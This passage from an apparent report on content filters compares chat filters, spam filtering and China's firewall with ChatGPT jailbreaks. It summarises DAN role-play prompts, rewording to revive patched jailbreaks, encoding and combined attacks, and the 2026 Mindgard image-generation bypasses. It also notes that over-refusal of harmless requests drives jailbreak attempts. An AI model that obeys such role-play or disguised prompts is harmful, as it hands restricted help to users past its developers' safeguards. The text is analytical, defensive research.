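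Allowing only pre-approved sentences prevents most of this but severely limits what people can say, because nobody can write out every harmless sentence in advance. *Comprehensive safety schema for ensuring appropriateness of language in online chat*, a Disney patent (Markman, O'Dell and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a list that includes "I want to play chess" but not the same sentence about checkers. The patent proposes letting people type more freely and then checking for innuendo, harmless words that sound like a forbidden one, and sudden changes in how players use a word.

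Disney's engineers wrote in a related patent application from 2013, *Real-Time Search and Validation of Phrases Using Linguistic Phrase Components* (O'Dell, Pak and colleagues, 2014), that the race to block unsafe messages "never provides a reliably safe environment for our guests." (Patent applicants have a reason to criticize existing methods, but this does match Goslin's experience with names.) They proposed generating a library of safe phrases, potentially numbering in the quintillions. This might well have caught the giraffe sentence. It would not have stopped secret codes, because the more phrases a system permits, the more information players can send in code. With a quintillion permitted phrases, two players who had agreed on a scheme could send a six-character code in a single message.

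### Scunthorpe and "unalive"

Lists of banned words also block innocent words. In April 1996 RISKS Digest (1996) reported that the internet provider AOL wouldn't let Doug Blackie register with the name of his home town, Scunthorpe, in the north of England. The second to fifth letters of the name spell an obscenity, and AOL's software searched for those letters without checking whether they formed a separate word. After talking to AOL's staff, Blackie found that he could register if he spelled the town "Sconthorpe".

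People now call this kind of false positive the Scunthorpe problem. The usual fix is to add a short list of permitted exceptions to the banned list, but somebody has to think of each exception, and the next company has to do the same. Years later, Facebook stopped Scunthorpe residents from promoting posts that named the town, according to The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them*. In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium said it was renaming one of its fictional gods, largely because automatic filters detected a slur in the old name.

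Blackie got through by changing one letter, which is also how people get real obscenities past such a filter. The software made both errors because it matched letters and had no information about meaning.

Social media users now deliberately do what Blackie did to register. *Stronger Together* (2025) discusses "algospeak", the words people use to avoid automated moderation. One of its examples is "unalive", which can mean "kill", "dead" or "suicide". Banning such words tends to move the conversation elsewhere. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes communities that also communicate through images and sounds outsiders don't recognise, much as Toontown's players used furniture.

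A code that fools the moderators may also confuse the intended readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured this by disguising 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, at five levels. They asked language models to detect the misinformation and, separately, to recover the original words. With misspellings, GPT-4o-mini still caught more than 80% of the statements at the heaviest level of disguise. With code words, half the statements escaped detection after an average of 2.7 substitutions, but a single code word cut the model's rate of correct reconstruction to 40%.

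The researchers used an old model as a stand-in for human readers. They also made up the disguises themselves, so no community had had time to learn them, and real users would probably understand their own codes much better. But the trade-off should hold for anyone who wants a large audience. A word like "unalive" that millions of people understand won't stay hidden from a model trained on what they write, although a code between two friends might.

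### From furniture to chatbots

Toontown's software could deliver a coded message without understanding it. It displayed a bed against a wall, and the players decided what that meant. A chatbot has to interpret a request before it can help. If it can't interpret a user's code, its answer will be useless, and if it can, its refusal training has a chance to work. A current chatbot would also easily recognise the giraffe sentence as innuendo. So even though two people can always agree on a code, it doesn't follow that one person can always get forbidden help from a chatbot.

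The argument applies better to the classifiers around the model, since a small classifier may miss a code that the larger model understands. (The mathematical argument later in the report starts from that gap.) It also applies to users who split a harmful plan into permissible steps. Like the boy with the sentence builder, they combine permitted pieces, but they do it in their heads, where no classifier can inspect the result.

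The amount of information that users have to get past a filter also matters. Toontown's players needed to send only a six-character code, because it opened a chat channel with almost no limits. Sending a page of 3,000 characters by arranging furniture would have taken 500 times as long, and few people would have bothered. A chatbot doesn't normally have a secret code that switches off its filter, so a user has to get the forbidden help itself past every check. The nearest equivalent is a universal jailbreak, which users can share on message boards as Toontown's players did with their codes.

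## Spam filters and state censorship: filters that leak and still work

Spam filters and China's internet censorship are the strongest evidence from before chatbots that a filter can fail daily and still do its job, whatever one thinks of its owner's aims. Junk mail gets through every day, but most users would still much rather have a spam filter than not. Few people hold spam filters to the standard Disney set for its chat system, in which nobody could ever harass a child. Anyone with a little money and patience can get around China's censorship, yet it keeps most citizens away from the sites it blocks.

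### How a statistical filter scores a message

Early spam filters used hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing some. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail.

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) proposed using software that counts words to filter spam. Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. For each word, the software compares how often it occurs in the two piles and calculates the probability that a message containing it is spam. Suppose a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the good mail. The filter doubles the good-mail count to 20, because Graham thought losing a real message was about ten times as bad as receiving an advertisement. The word's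 rates are then 200/4,000 = 0.05 in spam and 20/4,000 = 0.005 in good mail, so its spam probability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. The filter keeps every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigns 0.4 to words that appear in neither pile.

When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₅)]

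The filter treats the message as spam if P is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" had 0.99. A message with both words and no other evidence scores 0.9603/(0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. The formula wrongly assumes that each word is independent evidence, but the filter still worked well.

Innocent words lower a message's score. Graham wrote a lot about the programming language Lisp, and none of his spam mentioned it. If the message above also had two words with a probability of 0.01, its score would fall from 99.97% to about 25% and the filter would deliver it. This lets a friend mention sex without being blocked, but it also helps a spammer who can guess which words the recipient's friends use.

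Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. But he had tested it only on his own mail, and he admitted in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that his mail might be unusually easy to filter because it contained so many programming terms.

### The spammers' answer

Graham thought spammers would struggle even if they knew exactly how the filter worked. A disguised spelling of a rude word would soon become stronger evidence of spam than the word itself, because people's friends didn't spell it that way. Padding a message with random words wouldn't help either, since neutral words rarely rank among the fifteen words used to score a message.

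He was right about random words, but spammers could pick words typical of real mail. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues measured how much damage this could do by treating filtering as a game scored in points. The spammer earns 20 points for each message that gets through and loses one for each word he adds or changes, so he gives up on any message that would need more than 20 changes. The filter loses one point for each spam message it misses and at least ten for each legitimate message it blocks.

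The researchers trained a filter similar to Graham's on messages from a linguistics mailing list, including 481 pieces of spam, and tested it against a spammer's best response. They also built a second filter, which checks whether an innocent-looking message is what a spammer would get by disguising a piece of spam with as little effort as possible. The table shows the number of spam messages each filter missed, with the penalty for a false positive set at ten.

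| Spammer's move | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adds innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds innocent words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Dalvi and colleagues found that a filter that caught four fifths of the spam caught none once the spammer responded, and recovered completely once the defender allowed for that response. The recovery is less realistic than the failure, because they assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer acted exactly as the defender predicted. A real spammer knows less about the filter but can try something the defender hasn't thought of.

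When both sides could keep adapting, the game went in cycles. Spammers added certain innocent words until the filter associated them with spam. They then dropped those words, the association gradually faded, and the cycle restarted.

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail from 20 users and didn't update it for months, which was fine while spam hardly changed. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid. In 2003, about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, used one particular trick to disguise letters. Microsoft and others began detecting the trick, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Over the same period, a trick that was harder to detect, breaking words into pieces, rose from 7% of spam to 15%.

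### Retraining, reputation and reports

By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label one of their own messages as spam or good, and Microsoft could train a new filter on a million messages in about an hour. Speed mattered because filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old. Some new techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of release.

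Email providers also began to judge the sender as well as the message. Spammers can rewrite their text endlessly, but their mail has to come from some computer, so providers kept lists of the addresses of computers that had sent spam. Most lists were updated hourly, however, so some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour and then moved to another. Others rented home computers that criminals had infected with viruses, in one case for $3 a month each. Providers then introduced ways to verify which domain had sent a message. Spammers adopted these faster than honest senders did, since verification proved only that a message came from the domain it named. But it also let honest domains build up a good reputation that spammers could no longer exploit by forging the domain name.

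Neither spammers nor filter makers won. Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, but little of it reached inboxes. Both old and new filters did about as well on new spam as on old spam, which suggests that spammers may have been rotating through their tricks without getting better overall.

The same methods are still in use on a larger scale. Gmail now uses a language model trained on spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and malicious software. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), the model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information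 safe*.

If Gmail blocked exactly 99.9% of bad messages, it would still deliver about 10,000 a minute, or 14 million a day. But Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so each user would get about one every six months. The true rate is probably higher, because Google can count only the misses it learns of. Even if it were ten times as high, few people would give up email.

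### Why spammers need volume

Graham pointed out that spammers are businessmen. He put their response rate at 15 replies per million messages at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a catalogue sent by post, so spam pays only because sending it costs almost nothing. If a filter stops 99.9% of spam, only 1,000 of every million messages arrive, and at that rate the spammer has to send about 67 million to get one reply.

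Spammers' need for volume also makes a successful trick hard to reuse. A message that beats the filter earns almost nothing until the spammer has sent it to many people, and by then the provider has many copies. Software can match new mail against known spam, recipients complain, and the provider uses both to improve the filter. To avoid this, the spammer has to vary each copy while keeping every version innocent enough to pass. Schneier's smart child did not have this problem, because his program could spread among pupils without making any of them easier to catch.

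Many spammers responded to lower delivery rates by sending more spam, although Graham had hoped that good filters would make spam so unprofitable that people would stop sending it. The extra spam takes providers a lot of computing to handle but has little effect on recipients.

Spam filters also have an advantage over school web filters because the people they protect want them to work. Recipients will report missed spam without being paid. Dalvi and colleagues call one piece of delivered spam "a relatively insignificant event", and deleting it takes about a second, so providers can set a lenient threshold and accept some misses to avoid losing real mail.

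### Friction

Censorship is a harder case because some of the people it restricts want what it blocks. The Great Firewall stops people in mainland China from reaching many foreign websites. A well-known way around it is a virtual private network, or VPN, which routes a user's traffic through a computer abroad, where the block doesn't apply. In the mid-2010s, some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, and the government didn't punish ordinary people for using them.

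The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2018), in *Censored*, argues that leaks in China's censorship do the government little harm and may even suit it. She distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear means threatening people with punishment, friction means making information slower or more expensive to reach, and flooding means burying it under distractions. The Chinese government reserves fear mainly for journalists, activists and others with large audiences, and relies on friction and flooding for everyone else. Roberts compares friction to a tax. People have far more to read than they have time for, so a small delay or fee is enough to make most of them read something else.

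Roberts's best evidence is a 2015 survey of urban residents, only 5% of whom had ever got past the firewall. Many of the others had never used the internet or didn't know the firewall existed. But about 31% of respondents used the internet and knew there were ways around the firewall (60% were users, and 52% of those knew), so roughly five in six of the people who could have tried had never done so. When Roberts asked them why, they mostly said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother. Very few said they were afraid (Roberts, 2017, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). People may not admit fear in a survey, but the other answers are believable.

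Comparing mainland China with Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, gives a rough check on the block's effect. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) estimated that in 2014 Hong Kong had about 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user as the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and Hong Kong differs from the mainland in other ways. However, both places had the same Chinese alternatives to Twitter. Many of the mainland's Twitter users were probably foreigners, so the effect on Chinese citizens may have been even larger.

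The government could tighten the firewall. It already cuts off some VPNs during sensitive political meetings, and presumably leaves them alone for the rest of the year because foreign and Chinese businesses need them. As with spam, closing the last gaps would mean blocking a lot of traffic the censor wants to allow.

Friction works best when people don't notice it. Roberts found that people who saw an explicit notice that content was blocked became more likely to keep looking for the topic, and that users whose posts had been deleted by censors were more likely to keep posting about the same subject. She told Henry Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that internet users are "for the most part impatient", so a slow page or a buried search result steers them away without provoking them. Chatbots usually refuse requests openly, which creates the same sort of friction as the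 firewall but also shows users that there is something to get past.

### The Beijing experiment

It's hard to tell from surveys whether people avoid VPNs because of the cost or wouldn't use one even if it were free. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, examined this in an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, beginning in late 2015. They excluded students who already used such tools and randomly assigned the rest either to keep their ordinary, censored internet or to receive 18 months' free use of a fast, reliable tool worth $25 a month, which took less than a minute to set up.

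Nearly half of the students who were offered only the tool for getting round China's firewall never used it. Fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. So expense and inconvenience were not the only things that had kept students from foreign news, because most of them weren't looking for it.

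A random group of the students with free access also received four months of encouragement. For two months, Chen and Yang sent them newsletters about foreign websites and how their coverage differed from that of the domestic press. For another two months, they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for answers found on the Chinese-language site of The New York Times. Average time spent reading that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and students kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of these newly exposed students paid to keep it.

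The researchers concluded that students had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them. Fear is a less likely explanation, because a few newsletters and $10 would hardly have overcome it. The students also knew that the tool logged their browsing, and most who used it visited pornographic sites at least once (77% of the men and 62% of the women). This is weaker evidence against fear than it looks, since political news might be dangerous to read, while pornography is embarrassing. But students who were frightened of being caught would probably not have kept reading the news.

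News didn't spread far beyond the students who read it. If a student who regularly read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question on it correctly. Chen and Yang estimated that censorship would survive even if many more students had free access, but that also encouraging all of them to read foreign news would eventually inform the whole student population. They studied students when VPN rules were fairly loose, so the numbers may not hold for other Chinese citizens or later years. They also couldn't test how the government would react to a mass encouragement campaign.

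### When a leak is too much

Spam filters and the Great Firewall work despite leaks because spammers need volume, most citizens aren't determined to get around the firewall, and a single miss does little harm, though each of these conditions can fail.

Even in email, some attacks don't depend on volume. A spammer selling pills needs to reach millions of people, but a thief who wants one company's payroll password may need only one employee to open one message. He can write it for that person alone, so the provider has no copies to compare and may get no complaints until the money is gone. A 99.9% block rate, which is excellent against bulk spam, is therefore much less reassuring against this kind of attack.

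Most users are reluctant to get around a filter, but many will do it when the filter takes away something they already value. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts found that 53% of its mainland users kept using it. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. Many of the new VPN users then joined Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years, and some began reading about politics for the first time. The block worked in the narrow sense that Instagram lost almost half of its users in China, but millions of people also learned to get around every other block. A chatbot company that abruptly withdraws something its users are attached to could run the same risk.

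The condition that a miss does little harm fails most seriously for the requests that worry AI companies most, where one successful answer could help someone kill thousands of people. A leaky filter can still be useful in such cases. If a thousand people each try once to get dangerous help and the filter stops 99.9% of attempts, about one succeeds instead of a thousand, which is an enormous gain even if that one success is terrible. Against one determined person who keeps trying, the effort needed to break the filter is a better measure than the share of attempts it stops.

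Unlike email providers, chatbot companies also can't rely on users to report what their filters miss. Someone who receives spam is annoyed and presses a button to report it, but a user who has talked a chatbot into giving forbidden help has what he wanted and no reason to report it, so the company has to find the miss itself.

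## How ChatGPT users share and revive ways past its refusals

In ChatGPT's first year, users who got a forbidden answer didn't report it to OpenAI, but many went on Reddit and posted the prompt they had used. OpenAI could find many of the prompts its filter had missed by reading these posts. It blocked them, and users posted new versions.

### DAN and its successors

About two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, users of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT were sharing a prompt called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which asked the chatbot to play a character with no restrictions. Know Your Meme credits the first guide, posted on 15 December, to a user called Seabout. Business Insider instead names walkerspider, an electrical engineering student who wrote his version in about an hour. He had seen other users making "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one,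 partly because he thought the restrictions were also blocking harmless content.

Much of what people did with DAN was mild. Futurism reported that ChatGPT, when playing the character, would tell violent stories and give opinions about politicians. Users kept writing new versions of the prompt as OpenAI made old ones ineffective, in what Vice called "something like an arms race." When Vice's reporters tried it, ChatGPT agreed to play DAN but wouldn't say the worst word it knew, and said it had no government secrets to reveal. A chatbot can play the character and still refuse the request, so a screenshot of it announcing that it has no rules is poor evidence of a jailbreak.

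Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compiled the fullest record of this period in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months.

Most people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 79% posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The most active posted 36 over about eight months, quickly adapting them to newer models.

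Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these typically lasted 42 days and involved two accounts. The eleven larger families lasted 208 days on average. One of them contained the original DAN and its close variants, which users posted from January to October 2023. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's patches ended it. Its main successor combined several kinds of trick in prompts that were, on average, more than twice as long.

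New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites about three weeks later. By the autumn of 2023, those websites had become the main source of jailbreaks, and some offered a jailbreak and a chatbot together as a ready-made service. One family of prompts took more than three months to spread beyond Discord. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to keep it from being detected.

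### How well the shared prompts worked

To test how well the prompts worked, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, and checked by hand that the questions were relevant. They asked six language models each question five times with each of 55 jailbreaks, and counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question. The table shows the results for three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT.

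| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is less alarming than it looks, because ChatGPT hardly restricted several of the 13 subjects in practice. It answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak, and slightly fewer with one, because some jailbreaks had it play characters uninterested in writing campaign emails. The questions about illegal activity are a better test. The March version answered 5% of them when asked directly, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. GPT-4, the stronger model OpenAI had just released, did about as badly.

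All these models are long out of date, so the percentages don't show how often a jailbreak would work on ChatGPT today. But the change between the June and November versions shows what a patch could do. The average jailbreak went from working two times in three to one time in ten, while the answers to plain questions stayed the same. OpenAI had apparently taught the system to recognise jailbreaks, rather than making it more cautious about the subjects themselves. When the researchers attached the blocked prompts to a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 makes, the November version refused to answer that as well.

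A filter that recognises a prompt by its wording is vulnerable to rewording. Shen and colleagues used a program to make small changes to the blocked prompts, and usually needed fewer than ten attempts to beat the original success rate. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. The average jailbreak recovered less, to between 27% and 39% depending on the method, so the patch still stopped most reworded attempts. Last month's prompt would probably have failed unless the user spent a few minutes editing it, which gave it a fair chance of working.

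### Why refusal training left gaps

In the summer of 2023, *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, proposed two explanations for why so many different jailbreaks worked. Both start from the fact that developers train a chatbot in stages, first to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse certain requests.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls its first explanation competing objectives. Later stages of training don't erase the earlier ones, so the finished model still strongly tends to follow the user's instructions and continue text in a plausible way. These tendencies are usually compatible with refusing. A jailbreak makes refusal either break a harmless-looking instruction or become a very unlikely continuation of the text, and the earlier tendencies may then outweigh the model's training to refuse. DAN did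 this by burying the request under detailed instructions for staying in character. As a check, the researchers reversed the instructions in another attack of this type while keeping its form, and it no longer worked on any request.

The other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that refusal training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. A model learns from much of the internet, including rare languages, codes and file formats, but its examples of refusing come from a much smaller and more ordinary collection. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. More capable models can be more vulnerable to such requests. When the researchers disguised requests in one encoding, GPT-3.5 generally couldn't understand them, while GPT-4 could and sometimes answered.

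Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of presenting a request on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests that came from the companies' own safety testing. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude none. The most effective single attack combined several simple techniques and succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4. For every request, at least one of the methods worked on each model. On a larger set of 317 requests that the researchers hadn't seen while designing their attacks, the three best methods between them succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. (They judged only whether an answer was on topic, so some of the answers may have been wrong or useless.)

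Patching one technique at a time has limits, as a comparison of GPT-4 and Claude shows. A popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude specifically against harmful role play, so thoroughly that it also refused a harmless request made in the same way. That training did not protect Claude against other kinds of attack.

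The researchers concluded that larger models and more data wouldn't solve the problem alone, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, a point covered in the mathematical argument later in this report. They couldn't see inside either company's model, so they based their two explanations on which attacks worked and which didn't. Those explanations have held up fairly well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still finds that safety training covers fewer situations than a model's abilities do, this time by combining attacks that the model could resist separately. But OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggest that the size of this gap can change a great deal from one model to the next.

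### Who tries to get past refusals

Shared prompts show what the most active jailbreakers were doing, but not how many ordinary users tried jailbreaking. To study this, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024. The sample matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing careless and inconsistent responses, they had 906 regular users, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT.

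Of the regular users, 231 said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had intentionally refused. That is 25.5% of the group, or 27.7% of those who answered the question. About half of the 231 had done it more than once. If the sample is representative, around one British adult in eleven had tried this by the middle of 2024.

Most of the regular users had never had a request refused. Among the 351 who had, about two thirds tried to get past the refusal. In China, by contrast, most internet users who knew of ways around the firewall had never used one. The difference isn't surprising, since getting around the firewall meant finding and often paying for a tool, while a chatbot user can try to get past a refusal just by typing another sentence.

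People gave three main reasons for trying to jailbreak the chatbot, in almost equal numbers: entertainment, exploring what it could do, and wanting a particular piece of information. About a third of the men had tried, compared with a sixth of the women. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried, as were both the newest and the longest-standing users. Age made no clear difference. None of these characteristics predicted jailbreaking when Grosse and Ebert analyzed them together, so the survey does not help identify likely jailbreakers.

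The survey's definition of jailbreaking was broad enough to include both someone who pasted in a DAN prompt to get instructions for a crime and someone who politely rephrased a reasonable question. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. The researchers suggest that "exploring a new technology" would often be a better description than jailbreaking. They didn't ask whether the attempts succeeded.

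If so, a company could prevent many attempts by refusing less. Walkerspider's complaint in 2022 was about false positives, and a user who gets a sensible answer the first time has no reason to look for a way around the filter. Companies can also change what they forbid. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would have allowed erotic conversations, but postponed the launch early this spring after its wellbeing advisers objected, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). A more permissive policy would not stop people who want help with a crime, but it might make their attempts easier to spot by reducing the number of harmless ones.

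### Whether jailbreaks are getting more sophisticated

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) argues that jailbreaking is not an arms race for most users. The history of DAN still looks like one, since each patch led to a longer and more elaborate prompt.

The researchers assembled 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Some came from general users, and others from people likely to push a chatbot's limits, such as participants in two contests at the hacker convention DEF CON. Software scored each message for toxicity, meaning roughly how abusive, obscene or threatening it was. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. This gave about 36,000 successes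 and 74,000 failures, and they treated the remaining 2.1 million conversations as normal.

They then compared users' messages in a balanced sample of 103,981 conversations on twelve measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and how predictable the text was to a language model. Most of the differences were tiny. They measured these with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to score higher than the other. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016, and only three exceeded 0.15, the level below which they considered a difference negligible. The largest, 0.20, was for length, and means that a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time.

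People in the specialised groups didn't write noticeably more complex messages than the general public. There was also no sign that a few cases were vastly more complex than the rest. Creo and colleagues inferred that human jailbreaks have a natural limit on their complexity, perhaps set by what people can think up and put into words.

They also found that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month. The chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which they attribute to OpenAI's model updates. They concluded that defences are improving while attackers are not, and that "we are not in an arms race without end". They worry most about academic research, because publishing a very sophisticated attack could spread it to people who would never have invented it.

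This study's weak point is that it identifies jailbreaks by toxic language. A chatbot that calmly explains how to make a poison produces none, so the researchers would have classed that conversation as normal. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return would count as a successful jailbreaker. Shen and colleagues had measured the toxicity of the answers that jailbreaks produced, using different software but the same cut-off of 0.5. Only 0.01% of answers to the original DAN family, the best-known jailbreak, were toxic, so Creo and colleagues' method would have missed almost all of its successes. Even for a family that explicitly demanded swearing, the figure was only a little over 22%.

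Errors like these also make the groups look more alike than they are, since each contains many conversations that belong in another. Shen and colleagues, who identified jailbreaks by how the people sharing them had labelled them, did find that jailbreaks were longer, averaging one and a half times the length of other shared prompts. Jailbreaks also grew longer during 2023, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updated models. Longer jailbreaks were not reliably more successful than shorter ones, so this growth doesn't prove that attacks were getting stronger.

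Another weakness of the trend over time is that it comes from a single collection of ChatGPT conversations, WildChat. The other five collections either had no dates or covered too short a period. The table above provides a way to check the trend. Shen and colleagues tested the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in June 2023, the month when Creo and colleagues saw toxicity fall, and found that jailbreaks worked on it almost as well as before. Success rates fell sharply only with the November version. The June update may have made ChatGPT more polite without making it much harder to jailbreak.

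The apparent ceiling also has a simpler explanation. Fairly crude prompts worked through most of 2023, so users had little reason to write anything cleverer. Their behaviour in that period is a poor guide to what they would do against a filter that stopped the crude ones.

Even so, the study is probably right about most people. The survey found many casual attempts, and there's no reason to think that curious or bored people will work harder each year. Spammers similarly rotated through tricks without getting better overall. But the average attempt matters less when people can copy from each other. Pasting in a prompt takes no skill, however long it took to write, and in Shen and colleagues' data 28 persistent accounts supplied jailbreaks that anyone could use. Any arms race is between those few people and the company.

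### A patch cycle in 2026

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, twice got past ChatGPT's refusals in the first half of 2026. In February it described how to lead ChatGPT to produce nude images and put the faces of public figures on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard altered the prompt slightly and it worked again, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

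The second round began when a Mindgard researcher, Jim Nightingale, made a small change to a harmless prompt that was already popular online. ChatGPT responded with pictures of badly injured and restrained people, some of them sexualised, although the prompt hadn't asked for anything violent or sexual. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* (2026) gives the sequence of events that followed:

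1. In May, Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI and received an automated reply.
2. Some time later the original prompt stopped working, which Mindgard took to be an attempt to block it. Minor changes got past the block.
3. In June the BBC, which had reviewed examples of the images, asked OpenAI about them. OpenAI said it had investigated and added "additional safeguards against this type of prompt".
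4. Mindgard said that further small changes still produced disturbing images.

OpenAI had several safeguards that might have prevented this. Its documentation describes classifiers that check the text of an image request before the picture is generated, and a reasoning model that examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The request looked innocent, so the text classifiers had little to detect. The second check should have caught the images, since a picture of a bleeding woman is just as violent whatever words produced it. An output check is supposed to handle such cases, so its failure is more worrying than someone finding a clever prompt.

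It also suggests why the patches didn't last. A company can respond to a jailbreak by blocking its wording, by blocking prompts of the same general type, or by getting better at recognising the forbidden result. Blocking the wording is quick and stops few legitimate requests, but anyone can reword a prompt. Blocking the whole type lasts longer but stops more legitimate requests, such as ordinary role-playing games, which many jailbreaks closely resemble. Getting better at recognising the result takes the most work, but it is the only approach that doesn't depend on guessing what users will type next. OpenAI didn't say which it had done. Mindgard got past the early block easily, which suggests that it targeted the wording, while OpenAI's statement in June suggests a block on the whole type.

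Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits when chatbots look unsafe. The news reports also omit how many attempts each image took. In July Mindgard told Axios that the same technique worked on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios' reporters tried the prompt (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. If a revived jailbreak needs twenty attempts where the original needed one, the patch has made the jailbreak harder to use, even though it still works.

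In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that security researchers had fairly consistently got newer OpenAI and Google models to produce nude images.

### What a chatbot company can do that a filter maker couldn't

A company that runs its chatbot on its own computers can find out when a user gets past a filter, and can fix it for everyone at once. Home web filters ran on the family's computer, so their makers didn't find out when a child got past one and had to get each fix to every household separately.

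Every attempt to jailbreak ChatGPT, including those that fail, passes through OpenAI's systems, and the company uses automated monitoring and human reviewers to look for them. It can then use what it finds to test later models. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI built some of its safety tests from cases that its existing models had handled badly. It goes further for the most serious material, and its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, describes work to detect, block and report abuse. This monitoring reduces users' privacy, because a company can catch jailbreaks only by examining conversations, nearly all of which are innocent.

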